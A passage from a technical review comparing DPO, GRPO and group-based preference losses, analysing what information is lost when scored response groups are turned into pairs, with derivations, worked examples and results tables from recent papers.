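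Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also support improving the chosen response, although they measured a smaller effect. In a simplified model with a linear, normally distributed policy, they show that taking the best of $K$ samples strengthens the gradient when the policy is far from its target but, compared with ordinary pairs, reduces the curvature that helps optimisation when the policy is close to it. They then replaced the chosen responses in a preference dataset with the highest-scoring of the starting model's own samples. The resulting model beat one trained on the original data in 52.7 per cent of comparisons. A second round raised this to 58.6 per cent, but it also added more training and new samples from the improved model.

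Pan and colleagues also studied the case where the chosen responses are fixed and the current model generates the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The average gradient of the log-probability over a model's own samples is zero, so the rejected term averages to zero and the update is close to fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, fine-tuning on the chosen responses reached 35.8 per cent and this form of DPO reached 37.6 per cent.

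The source of the rejected responses can still matter in a mixed dataset. When Pan and colleagues made 10 per cent of the data on-policy, using rejected responses sampled from the model, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent with good chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent with poorer ones. The larger gain, nearly 5 points, exceeded any they obtained by changing the quality of the rejected responses. Raising the on-policy share to 20 per cent brought no further gain.

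## What the conversion to pairs discards

A preference pair keeps two responses from a scored group and the order of their scores. A selection rule can preserve more than that only through its choice of which pairs enter the dataset and how often. The conversion can lose five things:

- **The size of the score gap.** This drops out of the loss under every rule. A minimum-gap filter keeps the fact that a gap passed the threshold, and a rule that favours wide gaps makes such pairs more common. Once two pairs are in the dataset, though, a gap of 8 points counts the same as a gap of 0.2.

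- **The other $G-2$ responses.** A rule that keeps one pair per prompt discards them. A rule that forms every possible pair keeps them, along with their order.

- **The pass rate.** A pair of one right and one wrong response looks the same whether one or seven of the eight were right. Keeping every pair preserves the pass rate only if the loss adds the pairs up instead of averaging them.

- **Absolute quality.** The chosen response scored higher than the rejected one, but both may be poor. This also drops out under every rule, although a developer can refuse pairs whose chosen response scores below some floor. It matters less with a verifier, because the chosen response at least reached the right answer.

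- **The scorer's uncertainty.** A single score usually says nothing about its own reliability, so this information is missing before anyone forms a pair. A developer who scores each response several times can drop doubtful pairs, but the loss treats all the remaining ones as equally certain.

A method can use more than two responses per prompt and still discard their scores. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) study losses that compare several good responses with several bad ones. In their offline experiments, they sort responses by reward-model score, put the top eight in one set and the bottom eight in another, and then discard the scores.

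GRPO keeps the pass rate and the responses that a preference pair leaves out. It loses absolute quality when it subtracts the group mean, and it has no input for uncertainty. Only some versions keep the score gap.

### Score gaps and the standard deviation

The earlier group of eight responses scored 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1. A second group might have one response at 5.1, six at 5 and one at 4.9. DPO treats the best-versus-worst pairs from the two groups alike, although the score gap is 40 times wider in the first.

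With mean-centred advantages, GRPO preserves this difference: the top response gets +4 in the first group and +0.1 in the second. Dividing the advantages by each group's standard deviation removes it. The second group has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its advantages become +2, six zeros and −2, while the top response in the first group gets +1.75. GRPO then pushes the top and bottom responses slightly harder in the nearly tied group than in the widely spread one.

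*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the division as keeping every sign while weighting each group by the inverse of its spread. In groups of three or more, the relative spacing also survives, so the response scored 9 still has twice the advantage of the one scored 7. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference is left. Scores of 9 and 1 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 5.1 and 4.9. At that size, GRPO with division keeps exactly as much information about the scores as a preference pair does.

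Whether this does harm depends on the scorer. Enlarging a gap of 0.2 may help the model learn a fine distinction if the gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if the gap is mostly noise, the division enlarges the noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved win rates on two benchmarks of general instructions and made the responses more varied when the scores came from a reward model, but made little difference when the scores were sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where a reward model often gives nearly identical scores to similar images. The paper calls the resulting large advantages "illusory" and says they lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

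Right/wrong scores limit the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation can only lie between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this bound and compares it with fractional scores. In its recommendation task, a score can be the share of 40 people who named an item. If only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did, a 40-fold distortion that the paper treats as a worst case. One run with fractional scores and per-group division diverged after about 850 steps, while another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally.

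### The six unused responses

How much the other six responses would have changed the update depends on the scores. In the first group, the absolute deviations from the mean add up to 14, and the best and worst responses account for 8 of that. To roughly estimate the effect on the update's direction, suppose each response's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all responses to the prompt and an independent part, with the independent parts equal in size. The shared part cancels in both methods because the weights sum to zero. The cosine between the best-versus-worst update and the mean-centred GRPO update is then 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the group scored 5.1, 5 and 4.9, the cosine is exactly 1 because the six middle responses have zero advantage.

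A group scored only as right or wrong loses more. If one random right/wrong pair is drawn from a group with three right responses out of eight, the cosine between the pair's update and the whole-group update is about 0.52, because all the right responses carry equal weight, as do all the wrong ones. Real gradients are not independent (several wrong responses may share one mistake), so these figures show only the order of magnitude.

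On average, training on a random right/wrong pair moves the model in the same direction as training on the whole group. Using one pair instead of all of them therefore adds noise, which a larger batch of prompts reduces. A best-versus-worst pair always leaves out the middle of the group, so more data won't restore what the model could have learned from comparing a good answer with a fairly good one.

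Leaving out the middle responses has one benefit when scores are noisy. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as a true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and shows that noise can flip the sign of a response's advantage. This is most likely for responses near the group mean. Suppose the eight scores from 9 to 1 were the true values and the judge's noise had a standard deviation of 2. The response one point above the mean would then get a negative advantage about 30 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for the response four points above the mean. GRPO reduces the effect of these errors by giving small weights to responses near the mean. A best-versus-worst pair usually excludes those responses, but it is more exposed to a single large error at either end.

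### Poor chosen responses

Adding a constant to every score in a group changes neither the pair nor the advantages, so both methods make the best response more probable relative to worse ones even if no user would want it. This is reasonable as a first step away from the worst answers.

The age of the samples matters. In on-policy training, the model's next group on the same prompt may contain a better response, and the earlier best response then becomes average or below average. But a stored pair keeps the same chosen response for the whole run. Adding an NLL term makes this worse, because it directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, however poor it is.

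### The first update with right/wrong scores

For right/wrong scores, a short derivation shows what becomes of the pass rate. Write $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more probable. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses be right, so that the pass rate in the group is $p=k/G$, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the right and wrong responses. A right response deviates from the mean score by $1-p$ and a wrong one by $-p$. The mean-centred policy gradient is therefore

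$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-p)\,s_i=p(1-p)\,\bar s_+-(1-p)p\,\bar s_-=p(1-p)\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

The standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves both results for groups of any size.

The DPO update on one pair, with implicit margin $m$, moves the weights along

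$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_w-s_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. At the start of training $m=0$, so every pair has weight $\beta/2$. Averaging over all $k(G-k)$ pairs of a right and a wrong response gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

For a single prompt, then, all three updates start in the same direction and differ only in size. This is a mathematical result that depends on several assumptions:

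- The scores are right or wrong, and the group is mixed.

- The responses come from the current weights and this is the first update on them, so clipping has no effect.

- The policy still equals the reference model. Otherwise $m$ would not be zero for every pair, and GRPO's KL penalty would add a gradient of its own.

- Both methods treat response length alike. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens and plain DPO does not. If the right responses had 200 tokens and the wrong ones 800, GRPO would give each token of a wrong response a quarter of the weight it would otherwise have, and the directions would differ.

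A batch contains many prompts, so their relative weights still affect the total update. The table shows a prompt's weight for a group of eight responses, relative to a prompt with four right responses.

| Right responses | Mean-centred | Divided by the standard deviation | DPO, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1 |

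If a developer sums the DPO losses over all pairs instead of averaging them, the weight becomes $k(G-k)\,\beta/2$. Since $k(G-k)=G^2p(1-p)$, this matches the mean-centred column exactly.

Keeping the pass rate in the weight isn't obviously better. Bay and Yearick write that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, while Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, a proposal for a different training objective, object that GRPO gives those prompts too little weight. Both descriptions are correct because they use different baselines. Bay and Yearick compare against the gradient of the average success rate, which has weight $p(1-p)$, and dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of very easy and very hard prompts relative to that. Li and colleagues compare against a constant weight on $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, and both versions of GRPO give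 those prompts less weight than that.

A constant weight corresponds to a different objective. If $p$ is now the model's true probability of answering a prompt correctly, the expected value of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is the gradient of the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At its first update, averaged DPO therefore optimises the log-odds of a correct answer on each mixed prompt, while mean-centred GRPO optimises the success rate itself. Raising the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent is a large gain in log-odds but a small one in average accuracy.

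The experiments tend to favour giving extreme prompts more weight than the mean-centred update does. Li and colleagues removed the $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ factor from GRPO while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of training questions it always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it never answered correctly fell faster. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with starting pass rates from a real mathematics dataset. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not interfere with learning another. The division also makes every step at least twice as large, which could explain part of the difference if both runs used the same learning rate. None of these runs used stored pairs, so they are relevant to DPO only for the prompt weights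 at its first update.

### After the first update

The updates start to differ as soon as training changes the model. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight of a DPO pair falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.027 when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 10, and to 0.0007 at a gap of 50. This gap grows at different speeds for different pairs on one prompt, so their average update no longer points along $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$. It gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely separates.

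This limits a claim in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a preference method for models that use tools over many steps. It argues that DPO shares GRPO's pairwise optimisation direction and needs less compute. Each pair pushes the model in the same direction under both methods, but two sums of the same pairs with different positive weights can point in different directions. Agreement on each pair therefore does not guarantee agreement on the whole update after the start of training.

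GRPO's weight has no such saturation term. On fresh samples, it depends on how often the model is currently right. When the number of right responses to a prompt rises from three out of eight to seven, the mean-centred weight falls from 0.23 to 0.11, and at eight out of eight it is zero. Both methods therefore eventually stop learning from a prompt, GRPO when the model's answers agree and DPO when the model has separated the stored responses. Suppose a model makes three different mistakes on one problem and the stored rejected response contains only one of them. Training can make that response very unlikely, which shrinks the pair's weight, while the other two mistakes remain common and would appear in a fresh group.

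Refreshing the samples doesn't by itself prevent saturation in DPO. If the reference model stays fixed, a new pair can start with a margin far from zero because the policy has already moved away from the reference. Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes update the reference model along with the sampling model, which resets every margin to zero. If this reset came before every weight update, the margin would be zero at each update, and DPO would be a policy-gradient method with the constant weight $\beta/2$. Nothing in the loss would then keep the policy near the original model.

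### Two samples instead of sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested how small a group GRPO can use. They argue that the group matters mainly because it supplies contrasts between right and wrong responses, and less because it gives an accurate estimate of the average score. If so, two responses per prompt should be enough. Their advantages are +1 and −1 when one is right and the other wrong, and zero when both are right or both are wrong.

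No single pair contains the pass rate, but over many groups of two, the pass rate affects how often a group is mixed, with both right and wrong responses. A prompt with success probability $p$ produces a mixed group with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50 per cent at $p=0.5$ and 18 per cent at $p=0.1$. The average update is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average right and wrong gradients, the same as for large mean-centred groups. With one DPO pair from each group of two, the average first update also scales with $p(1-p)$. Taking one pair from each group of eight mostly loses this scaling, because about 99 per cent of groups are mixed at $p=0.5$ and 83 per cent at $p=0.2$.

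In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning. They trained each model for ten epochs on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with either 2 or 16 responses per problem, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The abstract of the paper's first version described GRPO with two samples as on a par with GRPO with 16, using one eighth of the responses and over 70 per cent less training time. The revised abstract, from January 2026, reported that two samples retained 98.1 per cent of the performance and took 21 per cent of the training time.

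That figure is a share of the final score, which includes what the model could do before training. For the DeepSeek model, average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent with two samples and to 43.8 per cent with sixteen, so training with two samples produced about 85 per cent of the gain from sixteen. It took 7 hours, compared with 38 for sixteen samples.

The small loss is also fairly consistent. Average accuracy was lower with two samples in 19 of 25 comparisons, including all 15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with two samples in 6 of 10. The largest drop in average accuracy was 4.9 points, for that model on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. Another measure counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. By this measure, the DeepSeek model scored 46.8 per cent with two samples and 56.4 with sixteen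 on AIME 2025, a harder competition. AIME has only 30 problems, so this result is noisy, but one would expect a loss there because hard problems need many attempts before a right answer appears.

Wu and colleagues answer this concern with a proof that two-sample GRPO is at least as likely to find a right answer if both methods generate the same total number of responses and the model doesn't get worse. In their main experiments, two-sample GRPO generated one eighth as many responses, so the first condition isn't met. For a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, ten epochs give 20 attempts with two samples and 160 with sixteen. If the model doesn't improve during training, the chance of at least one right answer is 64 per cent with 20 attempts and over 99.9 per cent with 160.

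The runs differed in more than group size. To keep 512 responses in every batch, Wu and colleagues used 256 problems per batch with two samples per problem, and 32 with sixteen. The two-sample run therefore had one eighth as many batches, so they raised its learning rate eightfold. Its larger number of problems per batch makes up for much of the noise from having only one pair per problem.

The comparison supports discarding most of a group only when scores are right/wrong, samples are fresh and the batch contains many different prompts. With right/wrong scores, every pair of a right and a wrong response has the same score gap, so discarding the gap loses no information. The pass rate is still reflected in how often groups contain both right and wrong responses. Wu and colleagues did not train on stored pairs, and they leave continuous scores to future work. A developer who has already generated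 and scored eight responses also faces a different choice, because using only two of them saves no sampling compute.

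## Losses that keep more of the group

Several losses use more of a scored group than DPO does and can still train offline. Some use more of the responses, and others use the size of the scores. In the formulas below, $u_i=\beta h_\theta(y_i)$ is the scaled log-ratio of response $i$.

### More responses per prompt

The closest extension of DPO splits the group into a set $P$ of good responses and a set $N$ of bad ones, then averages the DPO loss over every pair with one response from each:

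$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all-pairs}}=-\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$$

A verifier supplies the split directly, but with reward-model scores the developer has to choose where to cut. In one version of their method, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (*Multi-Preference Optimization*, 2024) cut at the group mean. In the earlier group of eight, this puts the responses scored 9, 7 and 6 in $P$ and the other five in $N$, which makes 15 pairs. Leng and colleagues take equal numbers of responses from the top and bottom, and drop any prompt where the scores of the two sets overlap. Splitting the same eight responses into two sets of four would put a response scored 5 in each set, so they would presumably drop the prompt.

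Three other losses compare the sets more directly:

- The margin loss, $-\log\sigma(\bar u_P-\bar u_N)$, is the DPO loss applied to the average $u$ of each set.

- The softmax loss compares one good response with all the bad ones together, and averages over the good ones:

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}}$$

- Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), the method of Gupta and colleagues, models a random draw from the whole group in which each response has a chance proportional to $e^{u}$. The loss is the negative log-probability that the draw comes from $P$:

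$$-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k\in P\cup N}e^{u_k}}$$

With one response in each set, all four losses reduce to DPO. On larger groups, each loss starts by pushing all the good responses up equally and all the bad ones down equally, because every $u$ is initially zero. At that point, the four losses differ only in the size of the step for a single prompt.

The losses begin to differ as training proceeds. Suppose one bad response has risen to $u=2$ while all other responses are still at zero. The margin loss pushes it down no harder than it pushes the other bad responses, all-pairs pushes it 1.8 times as hard, and softmax and MPO push it 7.4 times as hard. If a good response has risen to 2 instead, all-pairs pushes it up about a quarter as hard as the other good responses, which helps them catch up. MPO pushes it 7.4 times as hard as the others, because one very probable good response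 is enough to make the sum over $P$ large.

A ranked list keeps the order within each set as well. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by drawing the best response from the whole group, then the next best from those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(G)})=\prod_{i=1}^{G}\frac{e^{u_{(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{G}e^{u_{(j)}}}$$

This model works awkwardly on groups with ties or small gaps. On the eight responses, its first update pushes the worst response down almost twice as hard as it pushes the best one up. The two responses that scored 5 must be ranked in some order, and whichever comes first gets about three times the upward push of the other.

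*LiPO* (2024), which applies ranking losses from search engines to language models, found that the Plackett-Luce loss did no better than ordinary DPO. The paper attributes this to the loss enforcing the whole order but ignoring the label values. Its own loss, LiPO-λ, keeps the pairwise logistic form but weights each pair by how much swapping the two responses would change a ranking measure. The weight grows with the difference between their labels. LiPO-λ beat all the baselines, which suggests that extra responses help more when the loss also reflects how much better one response is than another.

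### The size of the score gap

The DPO derivation contains a direct way to use score sizes. At the optimal policy, the difference between two responses' scores equals the difference between their scaled log-ratios, and a developer who has the scores can fit that equation with a squared loss:

$$\Big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)]-[r_1-r_2]\Big)^2$$

This is the reward distillation loss, which learns from reward differences instead of preferences (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*). REBEL (2024) uses the same kind of regression in rounds, measuring each log-ratio against the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference model.

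A squared loss reaches zero when the difference between the scaled log-ratios equals the difference between the scores. That difference is 8 for the best-versus-worst pair in the group of eight, but only 0.2 for the nearly tied group, whose scores range from 4.9 to 5.1. DPO would keep widening the log-ratio gap in both cases. With a squared loss, however, the scale of the scores matters. At $\beta=0.1$, a score gap of 8 requires a log-ratio gap of 80, far more than most developers would want, so they have to rescale the scores or choose a larger $\beta$.

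If the developer applies the squared loss to all 28 pairs in the group, the first update weights each response in proportion to its score minus the group mean, which is its mean-centred GRPO advantage. An offline loss on self-generated data can therefore reproduce GRPO's first step, including the effect of score sizes, while the samples still come from the current policy.

Gupta and colleagues' weighted version of MPO, W-MPO, uses score sizes more cautiously. It adds $\alpha_w|r_i-\bar r|$ to each $u_i$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score, so responses far from the mean count for more. The table gives the push on each response at the first update, relative to the push on the best one. A negative number means training lowers that response's probability. All-pairs uses the split at the mean, and W-MPO uses $\alpha_w=0.5$.

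| Score | All-pairs | Plackett-Luce | W-MPO | Squared loss, all 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.82 | −0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.96 | −0.85 | −1 |

W-MPO uses the sizes of the scores only to weight responses within a group. In the nearly tied group, the added terms are close to zero, and the loss still separates the response scored 5.1 from the other seven at almost full strength. In a group of two, both scores are equally far from the mean, so the terms cancel and W-MPO becomes DPO.

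A loss that fits score differences also fits scoring errors. If a faulty score widens a gap from 8 to 80, the first push from the squared loss becomes ten times larger. NVIDIA used a less exposed loss, reward-aware preference optimization, for its Nemotron-4 340B model in 2024. One form of it replaces DPO's certain label with a probability $p=\sigma(\eta\,[r_w-r_l])$, where $\eta$ sets the scale. Up to a constant, the loss is

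$$-\,p\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)-(1-p)\log\sigma(u_l-u_w)$$

This loss reaches its minimum when $u_w-u_l=\eta(r_w-r_l)$, so it has a finite target like the squared loss. With $\eta=0.25$, the target probability $p$ is 0.88 for a gap of 8 and 0.51 for a gap of 0.2. The initial gradient is proportional to $p-0.5$, so replacing the gap of 8 with the faulty gap of 80 would raise it only from 0.38 to 0.5. Gupta and colleagues object that methods of this sort need a well-calibrated reward model, whereas MPO needs only a split into good and bad responses. The objection is fair when the scores come from a judge whose scale drifts between prompts.

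### Single responses and the missing constant

All these losses compare responses because comparing them removes the constant $Z(x)$. To train on one response at a time, a developer would need to know $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. Estimating it from a small group is unreliable. In the group of eight, for example, the response scored 9 would supply 81 per cent of the estimate with $\beta=1$.

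Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from 2025, avoids the estimate by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, these quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so $Z$ has an exact value, and the loss for a single response is

$$\big(q(y)-\beta\log Z-\beta h_\theta(y)\big)^2,\qquad Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

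If the reference model generated the eight responses, their estimated quantiles would be 1, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 (twice), 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss is zero when the policy makes the best response 10 times as probable as the reference model does, the response scored 7 about 2.9 times as probable, the response scored 6 about 0.8 times as probable, and the worst response less than 1/500 as probable.

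QRPO therefore gives each response its own target, without pairing it with another response. It keeps the response's standing among the reference model's outputs but loses the size of the score gap, since the best response has a quantile near 1 in both the widely spread group and the nearly tied one. *LiPO* found the pointwise losses in its comparison uncompetitive, but it predates QRPO, so its result doesn't show how well QRPO works.

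### Evidence from MPO

Gupta and colleagues compared MPO and W-MPO with DPO offline on UltraFeedback, using fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 16.6 per cent with Mistral and 16.9 per cent with Llama. MPO scored 18.4 per cent with both models, and W-MPO scored 20.3 per cent with Mistral and 20.1 per cent with Llama. Win rates near 20 per cent on this benchmark have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain from MPO alone is small relative to the noise, and the larger gain from W-MPO is less likely to be noise.

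Using score sizes did not always help. InfoNCA, which trains the model's distribution over the group to match a softmax of the scores, scored below DPO on both models. Adding only bad responses also helped little. A version of MPO with one good response against several bad ones scored below DPO on Mistral and 0.4 points above it on Llama.

MPO showed a larger gain on groups of five responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated itself, scoring 49.0 per cent with the top two responses against the bottom two, compared with 40.3 for DPO. This comparison is less informative because Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues instead of running DPO on their own scored data. Another DPO run by Meng and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues quote, reached 48.2 on the same model, so most of the apparent gain could come from the data or the scorer.

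### All-pairs as a less noisy DPO

On average, a random pair of one good and one bad response gives the all-pairs gradient at every update. Leng and colleagues use this to split the noise in random-pair DPO into two parts. Writing $g$ for a gradient and $\mu$ for its expected value,

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{all}}-\mu\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

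The last term is the noise from choosing a pair, and all-pairs removes it. Both methods minimise the same expected loss, so all-pairs changes how reliably training moves towards the minimum, but not the minimum itself. Several passes with a new random pair each time would also reduce the noise.

Memory has limited the use of these losses. Each response's gradient depends on the others' log-ratios, so a simple implementation processes the whole group and keeps every response's intermediate results until it can compute the loss. A group of 16 long responses can exceed a GPU's memory. Training on the pairs one at a time avoids this, but eight good and eight bad responses make 64 pairs, and the model has to process each response eight times.

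Leng and colleagues get the same gradient in two passes. In the first, the model computes every $u_i$ without storing anything for a gradient. From these numbers they calculate how the loss changes with each response's log-ratio:

$$c_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i}$$

They then hold the coefficients fixed and minimise $\sum_i c_i\,u_i(\theta)$, processing one response at a time and adding up the gradients. By the chain rule, this sum has the same gradient as the original loss at the current weights. Memory use hardly grows with group size, but the method needs an extra forward pass and new coefficients for every update. The coefficients play the same role as advantages in GRPO, except that they depend on the policy's log-ratios as well as on which responses are good.

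### GroupDPO's results

For the offline experiments in *GroupDPO*, Leng and colleagues sampled responses from 16 models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and scored them with a Skywork reward model. They trained fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B on groups of these responses. For each prompt, the two smaller models used eight good and eight bad responses, and the largest used eight responses in total. Every preference loss included an NLL term. The figures are averages over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following, or 13 for Gemma.

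| Method | Gemma 4B | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best-versus-worst pair | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that group losses consistently beat single pairs. The table supports this for the Olmo models when the single pair is random. On Gemma, no group loss beats random-pair DPO. The all-pairs loss has a smaller lead over best-versus-worst pairs, at 1.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.2 on the largest. On the largest model, the margin loss scores below best-versus-worst pairs and softmax ties with them.

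On the largest model, the remaining lead of all-pairs over best-versus-worst DPO comes almost entirely from tasks outside mathematics. On those tasks, all-pairs averaged 59.5, random-pair DPO 59.0 and best-versus-worst DPO 57.7. On the mathematics benchmarks, all-pairs averaged 59.6 and best-versus-worst DPO 59.4. Best-versus-worst pairs seem to have helped mathematics but lowered scores somewhat on the other tasks, and all-pairs avoided that drop.

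Tuning probably gives the group losses a slight advantage over best-versus-worst DPO. For the two smaller models, Leng and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ with each group loss and with random-pair DPO, but they report best-versus-worst DPO only at $\beta=2$. The runs also differ in how much text they train on. Each made 1,139 updates in one pass over the prompts, so with groups of 16, all-pairs trained on eight times as many responses as DPO. Gupta and colleagues compared MPO and DPO on Mistral-7B at equal training time, and MPO led at every checkpoint.

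Fairly small groups give most of the benefit. On Olmo 7B, all-pairs averaged 50.6 with two responses on each side, 51.7 with four and 52.0 with eight.

In the online experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base generated eight responses per mathematics problem during training, and a verifier split them into right and wrong. Random-pair DPO averaged 45.7 per cent over six mathematics benchmarks, all-pairs 46.6, softmax 47.3, and margin and MPO both 47.6. Without the NLL term, random-pair DPO averaged 43.5 and all-pairs 45.9, a wider gap than with it.

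### The null result on mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues had tried the same all-pairs loss a year earlier and found no substantial difference from using a single random pair. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own fresh responses to mathematics problems, each scored right or wrong. Adding a small multiple of the GRPO loss to the all-pairs loss made no substantial difference either. They report these comparisons as validation reward curves, without benchmark scores.

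The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The nearest comparison in *GroupDPO* is the online one, where all-pairs gained 0.9 points with the NLL term and 2.4 without it. Two of the six benchmarks behind those averages have only 30 problems each, and a gain of about a point could easily look like no substantial change on a validation curve. The source of the data most likely explains the larger offline gains. Sixteen models of very different sizes produce groups with large differences in style and quality, so a single random pair may reflect which two models wrote the responses more than what makes an answer good. One model's own answers to a mathematics problem vary less. The offline groups also give the NLL term more useful training data, with eight good responses per prompt, many probably from stronger models.

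Random pairs are also a weaker baseline when the scores come from a reward model. If one response is drawn at random from the top half of a group and one from the bottom half, their scores can be nearly equal, which makes the preference label unreliable. Right/wrong scores don't produce these near-ties. This would explain why best-versus-worst pairs recovered so much of the offline gain.

All-pairs removes less noise when a group is unbalanced. If the responses' gradients vary independently and by the same amount, then at the first update all-pairs has one eighth of a random pair's within-prompt noise for a group with eight good and eight bad responses. For a group with one good and seven bad, it has 57 per cent, because the single good response appears in every pair. Mathematics groups are often mostly good or mostly bad, so all-pairs helps less there.

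Refreshing the samples may also make single pairs good enough, because a later visit to the problem supplies a new pair, so the choice of any one pair matters less. Refreshing can't be the whole explanation, since the online *GroupDPO* runs also refreshed their samples.

The two studies also used different settings. Leng and colleagues used $\beta=5$ on log-ratios averaged over tokens, which for a 1,000-token response equals 0.005 on the total. Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.1 on the total, updated the reference model during training, and set a stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser unusually high. Adam normally takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy, so a less noisy loss makes faster progress at the same learning rate. A high constant weakens that effect. We can only guess whether this hid a benefit. Measuring how much the data source matters would require training with each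 loss on stored groups from a single model, with the same number of responses processed in each run.

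## Prompts that yield no pair

Developers who score responses as right or wrong lose some prompts before training begins. A preference pair needs a right response as the chosen one and a wrong response as the rejected one, so a prompt whose eight responses are all right or all wrong yields no pair. The scores of such a group also give GRPO no training signal, because every score equals the group mean. The standard deviation is zero too, so the advantage would be zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting it to zero.

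If the GRPO recipe includes a KL penalty, groups whose responses all get the same score can still change the weights, but only through that penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's 512 responses were either all right or all wrong. The KL penalty dominated the update on these problems.

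### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and samples its responses independently. All $G$ responses are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two events can't happen together, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

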